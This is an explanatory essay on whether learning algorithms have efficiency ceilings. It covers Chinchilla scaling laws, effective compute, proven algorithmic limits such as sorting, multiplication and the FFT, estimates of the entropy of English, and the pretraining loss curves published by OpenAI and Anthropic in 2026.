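# Theoretical ceilings on the efficiency of learning algorithms

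## What would a ceiling on learning efficiency be?

A learning algorithm is a procedure that lets a computer improve at a task by working through examples, without a programmer writing out the rules. Its efficiency is how much ability it produces for the resources it uses. For the large language models behind today's chatbots, the resource researchers measure most often is computation, and developers need several times less of it each year to train a model of a given ability. An efficiency ceiling would be the greatest such reduction that any method, known or unknown, could achieve on a given task with given resources. Nobody has measured one directly. The evidence consists of mathematical proofs, formulas fitted to past training runs and comparisons with the human brain, all of which depend on a few ideas about how training works.

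### Training, loss and compute

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. The function has many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start at random values. During training, a computer runs the model on real text, compares its probabilities with the token that came next, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable. It does this over billions or trillions of tokens. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, because probable tokens can have short codes. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the other methods of modern AI mostly harness the intelligence this process produces.

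The loss is the model's average surprise at the next token, where surprise is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came. A token given a probability of one half has a surprise of 0.69, a token given one in a hundred has 4.6, and a token given a probability of one has zero. A lower loss is better. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, is easier to picture. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reports a perplexity of 7.16 for the model Chinchilla on a standard set of Wikipedia articles, compared with 7.75 for an earlier model, Gopher. A perplexity of 7.16 means that the model's average uncertainty was about that of a choice among seven equally likely tokens. Losses on different texts are not comparable, because some texts are more predictable than others.

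Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. A standard model takes about six FLOP per parameter for each training token, so its training compute is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Numbers this large are easier to count in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten.

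### The scaling law

Loss falls as models and datasets grow, and it falls smoothly enough for a formula to describe it. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted their losses to

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have because human writing is not fully predictable. Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the entropy of natural text. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size. Even a perfectly trained network with N parameters falls short of the ideal predictor. The third is the loss added by finite training, since the model sees only a sample of text and makes a limited number of adjustments. A, B, α and β are constants that depend on the method and the data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives their fitted values as roughly 406,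 411, 0.34 and 0.28.

With these constants, Chinchilla's penalties are about 0.08 for size and 0.16 for data. Gopher used nearly the same compute but divided it differently, with 280 billion parameters and only 300 billion tokens. Its penalties are about 0.05 and 0.25, so its shortage of data raised the total much more than its larger size reduced it. Chinchilla also scored higher on MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, with 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0%.

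To find the best way to divide a fixed compute budget C, we substitute D = C/6N into the formula and find the N that minimizes the loss. At that point αA/N^α equals βB/D^β, which means that one percent more parameters would lower the loss as much as one percent more tokens. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) sets out the algebra and shows that if α and β are about equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with the budget. Hoffmann and colleagues' projections put it at 20 tokens per parameter for a model of 400 million parameters and just under 22 for one of ten trillion. This ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter is known as the Chinchilla rule.

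The rule is less exact and less general than its fame suggests. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the optimum in three ways, and one of them, a fitted formula, gave a 40-billion-parameter model for Gopher's compute budget, with enough compute left for about 60 tokens per parameter. The best ratio also depends on the training method. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) studied models that generate text by refining a whole passage at once rather than writing from left to right, and found that they need 2.2 to 6.7 times more data than the rule prescribes. The rule also minimises only the cost of training, so developers often train a small model on far more tokens than it recommends because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) used the formula to predict large runs from small ones, and the formula's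 errors grew as the gap in compute widened.

Still, the formula helps show what kind of limit E is. A better method can shrink A or B, or raise the exponents, and so reach a given loss with less compute. It cannot reduce E, which is a property of the text, so no method can bring the loss below E. But E does not determine the least compute needed to get within, say, 0.1 of it, which is what an efficiency ceiling would limit.

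### Efficiency gains and effective compute

Suppose that the usual method needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a loss of 2.0 and a new method needs only 10²³. The efficiency gain is then 10, or one OOM. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, use the same definition when they call one algorithm two times better than another if it achieves the same result with half the compute. They calculate that, for the largest models of its day, the Chinchilla rule was a gain of two to four times over the previous recipe. In image recognition, Hernandez and Brown (2020), cited in the same paper, found a 44-fold fall in the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012.

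The inventor in the example could also keep the budget at 10²⁴ FLOP. The new model would then be as good as one that the old method needs 10²⁵ FLOP to train. That larger figure is the new model's effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gains made since some reference date. If the old method followed the formula above and the budget was divided well, a tenfold increase in effective compute would remove about 30% of the loss above E. Halving the loss above E would take about a ninetyfold increase.

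Ho and colleagues formalize the idea by multiplying parameters N and data D by factors that grow exponentially with the calendar year. "Effective parameters", for instance, are N·exp(α′(Y − Y₀)), where Y is the year, Y₀ the reference year and α′ the rate of progress. Effective compute is then calculated from effective parameters and effective data. This is a reasonable way to measure a past rate. But an exponential never flattens, so the model can't represent a ceiling, and a good fit to past data is not evidence against one.

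A second complication is that an efficiency gain often varies with the amount of compute used. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the LSTM, an older design that takes in text one token at a time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, reports in a review of the evidence that the transformer's advantage in that comparison was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. Both budgets are tiny by current standards, so applying the result to modern training runs requires a long extrapolation. If the pattern holds even roughly, though, it makes little sense to ask how efficient a method is, or could become, without naming the scale.

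### Downward and upward gains

The invention in the example can be used for a downward gain, which is the same ability for less compute, or an upward gain, which is more ability from the same compute. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), measures downward gains, which it calls catch-up progress, by tracking the least compute anyone has yet used to reach a given capability.

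Downward gains, which lower the compute that a fixed ability requires, must end because that amount cannot fall to zero. Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, gives two examples in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). No software will ever get the performance of a top human expert out of a pocket calculator's computing power, and no one could train a generally capable AI with the compute that GPT-4 uses for a single forward pass, which is one run through the network to predict one token. These examples show that the minimum is well above zero, but not exactly where it is.

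Upward gains can be far larger than downward ones, because the ability is free to rise. The size of an upward gain is how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new method's result. Suppose two methods perform equally well at some small budget, but the loss above E falls as compute to the power −0.10 under the old one and −0.15 under the new one. (The numbers are invented, but transformers and LSTMs differ in this way.) At a budget a million times larger, the new method can match the old one's loss with a hundredth of the compute, a downward gain of 100, or two OOMs. If the new method uses the whole budget instead, the old one would need a thousand times as much compute to match it, an upward gain of three OOMs. If the old method levels off at a loss that the new one goes below, no amount of compute would let it catch up, and the upward gain has no finite value.

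A method can also reduce the compute needed to match existing performance without improving the best performance a larger budget can achieve. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a larger existing one, called the teacher. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's abilities for about 3% of the teacher's training compute. That is a very large saving if the compute used to train the teacher is excluded. But distillation by itself does not let a developer with the teacher's full budget produce a model better than the teacher.

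So the two kinds of gain may have different limits. Forethought's estimates of the remaining room are for upward gains, and it warns that the room for downward gains could be much smaller. If ability is measured by loss, upward gains stop at E, where there is nothing left to predict. A model near that floor might still get better at proving theorems or running a company, because training after text prediction can also improve those abilities.

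### Examples, computation and storage

Training uses examples, storage and computation, which the scaling law measures as D, N and 6ND respectively. Each can reach a limit separately. A task's sample complexity is the number of examples a learner needs to reach a given accuracy, and it can be small even when the computation required is enormous. For example, a few pages of text and their encrypted version may be enough to determine a secret key, but every known way of finding the key takes more steps than all the world's computers could perform. Storage also has a minimum, because a model that answers from memory has to store the facts.

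Using less of one resource often means using more of another. Small models trained on far more tokens than the Chinchilla rule recommends take up less storage, but they use more training compute than a larger model would need to reach the same loss. A claim that learning is near its limit therefore has to name the resource, because learning can be near its limit in the number of examples it needs but not in the computation.

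Energy does not belong on this list, because the physical limit on it applies to hardware rather than to learning algorithms. Landauer's principle, which the physicist Rolf Landauer proposed in 1961, sets a minimum amount of heat that a computer must give off whenever it erases a bit. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that this allows about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule and, at some ten erasures per operation, 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. Current chips manage around 10¹³, which leaves room for about 6.5 OOMs of improvement. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, might go further. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 28 megawatt-hours on current chips and, at the Landauer limit, roughly the energy that brings a small cup of water to the boil. The number of operations would be the same in both cases, because it depends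 on the algorithm. Gains from hardware and algorithms multiply, and either kind of progress can stop while the other continues.

### Proofs, reference points and diminishing returns

People who argue about how close learning efficiency is to its limit use three kinds of evidence that are easy to confuse.

The strictest ceiling is a lower bound, a proof that no algorithm, including any discovered in the future, can solve a problem with less than a stated amount of some resource. Someone who has to identify a number between 1 and 1,024 from yes-or-no answers needs ten of them in the worst case, because no question is sure to rule out more than half of the remaining candidates. But the proof covers only the problem as stated. Someone who knows beforehand that the number is a power of two has only eleven candidates and needs at most four questions. Real learning tasks are full of helpful structure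 like this, and much of the difficulty in applying lower bounds to AI is deciding how much structure to assume.

The human brain is the usual reference point for learning efficiency. It shows that its level of efficiency is possible, but there is no reason why that level should be the limit. Forethought points out that evolution is a blind search, that signals in the brain travel slowly, and that people spend only a small part of their lives in focused study.

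Reference points such as the human brain thus give a lower bound on the ceiling, and proofs give an upper bound. Suppose that training a model with the abilities of a human expert takes 10²⁸ FLOP, a figure that Forethought uses for illustration, and that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴. Then a saving of four OOMs is possible in principle, provided that the estimate for the brain is right and that its inborn structure doesn't account for further compute. If somebody also proved that no method could do it with fewer than 10²⁰ FLOP, the ceiling for that ability would lie between four and eight OOMs, and other evidence would be needed to narrow the range.

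Diminishing returns, unlike a ceiling, concern how hard the next improvement is to find. If every tenfold gain takes ten times as much research as the one before it, progress under a fixed research budget becomes very slow, even if there is no ceiling. Forethought likewise notes that progress could slow long before it reaches physical limits, because of diminishing returns, regulation or other causes. A slowdown in a chart of past gains may therefore mean that a ceiling is near or only that researchers have used up the easy ideas, and it looks much the same whether the ceiling is one OOM away or twenty.

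## Have supposed limits on other algorithms held?

Computer scientists were studying the limits of algorithms long before anyone trained a language model. Their results include proven limits on efficiency, and also show how often experts were wrong about limits they believed in but had not proved.

### Sorting, where the ceiling is known

Suppose an algorithm must sort 1,000 different items and can learn about them only by comparing two at a time. The items may arrive in any of 1,000! orders (1,000 × 999 × 998 and so on down to 1), and each order needs a different rearrangement. A comparison has two possible results, so k comparisons can give at most 2^k different sequences of results. If 2^k is smaller than 1,000!, at least two starting orders give the same sequence. The algorithm then rearranges both in the same way and gets one of them wrong. For n items, k must therefore be at least log₂(n!).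 For 1,000 items this is 8,529.4, so every such method needs at least 8,530 comparisons in the worst case.

Merge sort comes close to this bound. It splits the list in half, sorts each half the same way, and merges the halves by repeatedly comparing their first remaining items and taking the smaller. For 1,000 items it never needs more than 8,977 comparisons, about 5% above the bound. A crude method that compares every pair needs 499,500. The efficiency ceiling relative to the crude method is therefore a gain of about 59 times, and merge sort achieves 56. With a million items the ceiling rises to about 27,000 times, because the number of comparisons the crude method needs grows much faster than the bound.

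The proof covers only methods that sort by comparing items. If the items are exam marks from 0 to 100, a program can count how often each mark occurs and then write the marks out in order, without comparing any two of them. This takes little more than one step per item. It doesn't contradict the proof, because it relies on the known range of marks, which the proof doesn't assume.

Most problems have a less tidy history. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 algorithm families, where a family is the set of methods for one problem. About half had improved little or not at all since their first algorithm, while 14% had improved enough to transform how people could use them. For problems of moderate size, 30% to 43% of the families had gained at least as much from better algorithms as users gained from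 better hardware. A family that stops improving may have reached a proven bound, as sorting has, or may just be waiting for someone to find a better method. (A few problems have no fastest algorithm at all, only an endless series of faster ones.)

### The limit at n log n

log₂(n!) grows roughly like n log n. Multiplying large numbers and computing Fourier transforms also seemed to have this limit, but there was no proof.

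The supposed limit on the speed of multiplication did not hold. The school method multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, which takes about n² steps for two n-digit numbers. Mathematicians thought for millennia that nothing could be faster, until a 23-year-old student found a quicker method in 1960, as Murtagh (2026) recounts in *Mathematicians still don't know the fastest way to multiply numbers*. In 1971, Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen found a much faster method and conjectured that about n log n steps could be enough. Harvey and van der Hoeven proved this fifty years later in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*. CNRS's *A faster method for multiplying very big numbers* named the remaining challenge as proving that no method can be faster still.

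On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that multiplies n-digit integers in asymptotically fewer than n log n steps. In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, Harvey (2026) wrote that most of the other startling results in the release "were at least supposed to be true", but that this one was not supposed to be.

The method depends on the Fourier transform, which calculates how strongly each frequency is present in a signal, such as N samples of a sound. Fast multiplication uses the transform to add up columns of digit products. For 1234 × 5678, the columns add up to 5, 16, 34, 60, 61, 52 and 32, and carrying turns these sums into 7,006,652. A Fourier transform puts the digits of each number into a form where one multiplication per position is enough, and a reverse transform recovers the column sums. *What AI math is like* (Vitalik, 2026)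 explains how the new algorithm speeds this up. The algorithm arranges the values in a box with many dimensions, one for each of a set of prime numbers, and transforms along all the dimensions at once. The steps that coincide form a simpler operation, the Walsh transform, and a very large batch of Walsh transforms can share a little of their computation.

The improvement was tiny. The number of steps now grows as n(log n)^(1−ε), where ε was about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵⁵ according to Big O Speedrun, a website that tracks such records. A companion result for the Fourier transform had an ε of 10⁻¹³. For a million samples, log₂ n is about 20, and 20 to the power 10⁻¹³ exceeds one by only 3 × 10⁻¹³. The standard method, the fast Fourier transform, takes about 20 million steps at that size, so the new algorithm would save six millionths of a step, even if it had no extra overhead.

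In *Faster Fourier Transform*, Cook (2026) called the result useless for now but suggested that the gap might grow. The gap soon grew, and by 12 October Big O Speedrun listed values of ε above 10⁻³ for both problems. On 24 November, OpenAI proved that the exact order of the Fourier transform in the linear-circuit model is about N times the square root of log N.

A linear circuit computes its outputs through a series of gates, each of which forms a weighted sum of two values already available, and its size is the number of gates. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) describes where the square root comes from. The algorithm writes a Walsh transform as a long product of simple operations and processes many inputs together. In almost every position, a polynomial whose degree grows only like the square root of the number of operations gives the exact result, and the algorithm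 corrects the few exceptions separately. For the lower bound, OpenAI showed that any much smaller circuit would provide a way to split a related matrix into a very simple part and a part with few nonzero entries, and that no such split exists.

In 1973 Jacques Morgenstern proved that a circuit needs N log N gates if none of its constants is larger than one in absolute value. The new result is consistent with that theorem, since a faster circuit can use larger constants, but it refutes the belief that Morgenstern's restriction made no difference.

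Experts were wrong about the limit, but even the full improvement is modest at realistic sizes. For a million samples, the improvement factor is the square root of 20, or about 4.5, so Maier calculates that a perfect implementation could be at most four to five times faster than the FFT, before counting any overhead. A tenfold saving would need about 10³⁰ samples. By comparison, the FFT, which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, was about 50,000 times faster for a million samples than the direct calculation it replaced, which took about N² steps.

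### Other limits that moved, and some that held

New algorithms beat other supposed limits in the same weeks, including one for 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Researchers had long assumed that 3SUM takes about n² steps, and used this to argue that many other problems are hard too. Big O Speedrun records a method that takes n^1.9992 steps and, within days, one that takes n^1.962. For a million numbers, the second is less than twice as fast as n², ignoring constants, but every argument that relied on exactly n² now has a false premise. Claims that some learning tasks take too long to compute also rest on unproved assumptions about hardness.

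For matrix multiplication, by contrast, the ceiling on efficiency appears to be lower than many researchers expected. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two n × n matrices by the school method takes about n³ multiplications. Strassen reduced the exponent to 2.81 in 1969, and by 2024 others had reduced it to about 2.371. Many researchers expected it to reach 2, the lowest possible value, because the answer has n² entries. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports OpenAI's claims that it reached an exponent of 9/4 in October and proved in November that no algorithm can do better.

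This result bears directly on AI because multiplying matrices takes up most of the compute in training, and the 6ND formula counts the operations of the school method. The proof gives a lower bound of n^(9/4)/2 multiplications for n × n matrices, however many additions are used. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, this is about 5 × 10⁸, against 10¹² for the school method, so the number of multiplications can fall by at most a factor of 2,000, or 3.3 OOMs. No known practical method comes near this limit. Training could also avoid the bound, which applies only to exact products of arbitrary matrices. Training can often tolerate rounding errors, skip entries that matter little, or use a design that needs fewer products.

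Linear programming shows that a limit on known methods need not be a limit on the problem itself. The task is to find the best value of some quantity under constraints that are all weighted sums, such as the cheapest mix of foods that supplies enough of every nutrient. Efficient methods have existed for decades, but the number of operations they needed grew with the number of digits in the data, so stating the food prices more precisely could require more operations. Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* that OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm on 24 November, meaning one whose number of operations depends only on the number of variables and constraints.

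OpenAI also proved a new limit that day, on the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear programs. The method treats the permitted solutions as a many-sided solid and walks along its edges from corner to corner. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture held that a reasonably short walk always exists. OpenAI disproved it, so no version of the method that visits only exact corners can be fast on every problem. But programmers were avoiding this limit before it was proved. Huiberts points out in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that real software doesn't keep to exact corners. It commonly shifts the constraints slightly before starting, and Huiberts and colleagues had already shown that simplex methods with such shifts run in polynomial time.

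Some suspected limits did hold. The October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which many specialists had doubted, according to Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The proof implies that for a class of optimization problems, no efficient algorithm can guarantee better approximate answers than standard methods already do, unless P = NP (every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve). Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) gives the example of choosing the fewest junctions in a road network so that every road touches at least one of them. A simple method never picks more than twice as many junctions as necessary, and no efficient method can guarantee a factor below two unless P = NP.

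A neat number is weak evidence that a limit is real. *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) discusses a version of the travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of places. From 1976 the best known efficient method guaranteed a trip at most 1.5 times the shortest, and some researchers thought that 1.5 was the limit. In 2020 a new method lowered the figure by 10⁻³⁶.

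These cases aren't a fair sample of believed limits. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI's October release covered 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems the company gave its model. False limits are probably overrepresented among the solved problems, because refuting one takes only a single algorithm, while confirming a true limit takes a proof about every possible algorithm.

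### From exact problems to learning

Sorting and multiplication have one right answer that anyone can check, but developers train a language model to reach a low loss on text it has not seen, and many different parameter settings would do that equally well. To prove that every training method needs at least a certain amount of compute to reach a given loss, a mathematician would need an exact description of human writing. Nobody has one, so proofs must use a simplified stand-in for the data, which may lack structure that makes real text easier to learn.

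Without such a description, the safe bounds are very weak. A method that uses all of Chinchilla's training tokens and sets all of its parameters must read the tokens and write the parameters, which takes around 10¹² operations. Chinchilla's actual training took about 6 × 10²³, more than 11 orders of magnitude more, and a learner that needed less text or fewer parameters could go below 10¹². This doesn't make a gain of that size likely. Matrix multiplication has an equally obvious lower bound, n², which no algorithm can reach.

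The supposed n log n limit survived half a century of expert effort and was still wrong. The belief that current training methods are near the best possible rests on a much shorter record. But the fall of the old limit isn't a reason to expect large gains in AI, because it changed so little at practical sizes. Vitalik calls most of the new algorithms "galactic", meaning that their constant factors are too large for them to be worth using on any input people actually have. An efficiency ceiling for AI concerns the compute needed at a particular scale, so it has to include constant factors.

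Learning algorithms could have more room for improvement than the Fourier transform did. The FFT exceeded the true minimum only by a power of log N, which grows extremely slowly. In the scaling law, loss falls as a power of parameters and data, so a small change in the exponents matters much more. If a better method raised both exponents by 10%, halving the loss above E would take about 60 times as much compute instead of 90, and the saving would multiply with each further halving.

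## How close are language models to the entropy of their data?

No learning method can achieve a loss below E, the irreducible loss in the scaling law. Researchers don't know E for the text that today's models predict, so they can't say exactly how much prediction could still improve. People have estimated the unpredictability of English with guessing games, and machine-learning researchers have estimated E by fitting curves to training runs. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also published the losses of their own models. All of this evidence puts E below the best losses so far, but it leaves a wide range for how far below.

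### Why entropy is a floor

Suppose that in some text the phrase "a cup of" comes before "tea" three quarters of the time and before "coffee" the rest of the time. A model that gives "tea" a probability of 0.75 has an average surprise of 0.75 × 0.288 + 0.25 × 1.386, or 0.562. This is the lowest average any model can achieve, and it is the entropy of the source. A model that gives each word a probability of 0.5 averages 0.693, and an overconfident model that gives "tea" 0.9 averages 0.655. The amount by which a model's average exceeds the entropy, 0.131 for the first of these two models and 0.092 for the second, is its divergence from the source.

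The same split works for any source. If p(x) is the true probability of an outcome x and q(x) is the probability the model gives it, the expected loss is

−Σ p(x) ln q(x) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x) + Σ p(x) ln [p(x)/q(x)]

The first term on the right is the entropy. It doesn't contain q, so training can't change it. The second term is the divergence, −Σ p ln(q/p), which can't be negative. This is because ln z ≤ z − 1 for any positive z, so Σ p ln(q/p) is at most Σ p(q/p − 1) = Σ q − Σ p = 0. The divergence is zero only when the model's probabilities match the true ones everywhere.

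In running text, p is the probability of the next token given everything before it, so the entropy depends on how much of the earlier text the predictor has access to. For example, the last word of a detective story is easier to predict for someone who has read the rest.

Entropy also limits compression. Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence* that a token the model gave probability q takes −log₂ q bits to store, and that practical coding methods come within a couple of bits of the sum over all the tokens in a long text. No method can store text in fewer bits than its entropy, on average, because that would require a predictor better than the true probabilities.

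### Guessing and gambling

Claude Shannon tried to measure the entropy of English in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). He used an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, which would have an entropy of log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits per character, if every character were equally likely. Subjects saw the beginning of a passage and guessed the next character until they got it right, and Shannon recorded how many guesses they took. An identical guesser could rebuild the text from those numbers, so they carry the same information as the text. Shannon used the frequency of each number to calculate upper and lower bounds on the entropy. When subjects could see the previous 100 characters, their first guess was right about 80% of the time, and the bounds were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. Both bounds assume an ideal guesser, who always tries the most likely remaining character first.

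Thomas Cover and Roger King replaced the guesses with bets in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English* (1978). Their players divided their capital among the 27 symbols, and the bet on the correct symbol paid 27 for 1. A player who bets a share b of the capital on the correct symbol multiplies the capital by 27b. The capital's growth therefore gives the average of −log b, which is how a language model's loss is also measured. Cover and King estimated the entropy at about 1.3 bits per character, which corresponds to capital growing about elevenfold with every character. Since people don't know the true probabilities, their losses give only an upper bound on the entropy.

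Language models have since gone well below the gamblers' figure. Chinchilla's loss under the scaling law is about 1.94 nats per token, or 2.8 bits. If a token averages four characters, that is 0.7 bits per character, about half what the gamblers achieved and near the bottom of Shannon's range. The comparison is rough, because the games left out capitals and punctuation and Chinchilla's training text included web pages and computer code. But it suggests that much of what looked random to people in 1978 was predictable.

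### The fitted floor

Hoffmann and colleagues' fit gives an E of 1.69. Adding Chinchilla's penalties for model size (0.084) and data (0.163) brings its loss to about 1.94. On these figures, even a perfect predictor of the same text would have reduced Chinchilla's loss by only 0.25, or 13%.

Halving the reducible loss takes about 91 times as much compute, because the number of parameters has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/0.34), or 7.7, and the number of tokens by 2^(1/0.28), or 11.9. With the same method, bringing the loss from 1.94 to 1.81 would take around 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and bringing it to 1.75 would take around 5 × 10²⁷.

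Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from Hoffmann and colleagues' plots and found that the published formula fitted them badly. The optimizer that searched for the best constants had stopped too early, and rounding the constants for publication added further bias. The published margins of error were also so narrow that they would have required more than 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500. The refit gives E as 1.82, with exponents of about 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data. The losses below come from applying both formulas to the same models.

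| Model | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 2.58 | 2.53 |
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Unlimited parameters and tokens | 1.69 | 1.82 |

The two formulas' predicted losses differ by 0.05 or less for models that someone could train, but their floors differ by 0.13. The refit, which uses the same experiments, lowers the estimate of Chinchilla's reducible loss from 0.25 to 0.16. Halving that loss would then take about 49 times as much compute, instead of 91 times.

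The floor is sensitive because an optimizer fits E together with four other constants, and nobody measures it directly. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the original procedure, which starts from each of 4,500 combinations of values on a grid, adjusts the constants step by step to bring the curve closer to the observed losses, and keeps the set with the smallest error. A higher floor with steeper exponents can describe the observed runs almost as well as a lower floor with shallower ones, and only runs very close to the floor would show which is right. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) notes that at large enough budgets E would dominate the loss, and all ways of dividing the compute would work equally well. The runs behind these fits were far from that point.

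The shape of the curve is also an assumption. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* lists several alternative formulas, including one that Jared Kaplan and colleagues proposed in 2020. That formula has no constant term, so its loss goes to zero as parameters and data grow. Text is not perfectly predictable, so the formula can't be right at the extreme, but it fit the training runs of its time well. Even a perfectly estimated E might exceed the entropy of the text, because it would include the loss from anything this kind of model can't learn at any size, such as clues outside the stretch of text it can process at once.

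### The curves from OpenAI and Anthropic

Until November 2026 outsiders had little to compare with these fits, because leading developers kept their losses secret. Pachocki then published figures for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists the main ones: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a recent model that solved a series of long-open mathematical problems. A loss of 0.76 is a perplexity of 2.1, close to the uncertainty of a coin toss. Pachocki expects further abilities that change the field to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but he doesn't know which. The test text is OpenAI's own source code, which is far more predictable than ordinary writing, so these losses don't show how far the models are from the 1.69 or 1.82 of the Chinchilla fits.

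Progress on this measure was very uneven. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little in loss. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI testing organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and 0.156 a year afterwards. If the loss kept falling at the faster rate from the 0.732 of OpenAI's unreleased November model, it would enter Pachocki's window within about three months.

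There are several reasons to doubt that learning suddenly became seven times faster. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, partly because recent models train on more code, which would lower their loss on a code test without making them better at predicting text in general. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape is an artefact, but he notes that the test set is small and that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, and the figures may understate progress during the flat years.

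In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum contributor gw suggests instead that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied all the research accumulated in the meantime at once, with plenty of unused computing power available. The sudden drop would then be ordinary progress that arrived late. The loss fell by about 0.05 a year on average from GPT-4 in March 2023 to the internal model of November 2026, which is twice the slow rate but only a third of the fast one.

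Anthropic replied on 4 December, when its chief science officer published its own loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to Pachocki's proposal that developers agree on limits based on it. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) lists the values. Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023, three versions of Claude Sonnet stayed at 0.279 from June 2024 to February 2025, and Mythos Preview reached 0.250 in April 2026. Fable 5.2, the strongest released model, is at 0.237, and an internal model from November is at 0.225. Anthropic measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared.

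Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.02 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, then by 0.025 in the seven months from Mythos Preview to the November internal model, or about 0.043 a year. 机器之心 describes the curve as much steeper in 2026, but that depends partly on which models are included. Nearly half of the later fall came between Fable 5.2 and the internal model. The earlier part of the curve consists of released models, which come out some time after training, so adding internal models at the end makes the recent decline look steeper. Anthropic's figures therefore don't confirm a break as sharp as OpenAI's.

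### Does either curve show a floor?

A model close to its floor would improve by less and less with each increase in resources, and neither curve has started to flatten. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) takes OpenAI's figures as evidence that pretraining still has room to improve, but he would like to see them plotted against training compute. That would be a better test, because a curve plotted against time can keep falling near a floor if developers train each new model with enough additional compute. Anthropic, at least, doesn't seem to have relied on enormous runs. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less, according to 机器之心.

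No model's average loss can be lower than the entropy of the data, so a loss of 0.732 on OpenAI's code shows only that the entropy of that code is at most about 0.732. It could be 0.70 or 0.40. If it is 0.70, the step from GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 to the internal model's 0.732 removed nearly half of the remaining reducible loss. If it is 0.40, the step removed 8%. If loss on this code fell with compute at the rate in Hoffmann and colleagues' fit, the improvement would correspond to a 67-fold increase in effective compute in the first case and a 1.7-fold increase in the second.

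### Entropy for observers with limited computation

Shannon's entropy doesn't account for the time needed to compute a prediction, which is limited for any real model. Suppose a web page gives the product of two secret 300-digit prime numbers and then the primes themselves. The product determines the primes (except for their order), so their entropy given the product is almost zero. But no known method could find them in a reasonable time on ordinary computers, so a language model's loss on most of their digits would be about as high as on random digits. If the page gave the primes first, a predictor that could multiply would be able to predict the product. The total entropy is the same for both orders, but a real predictor's total loss would be much higher when the product comes first.

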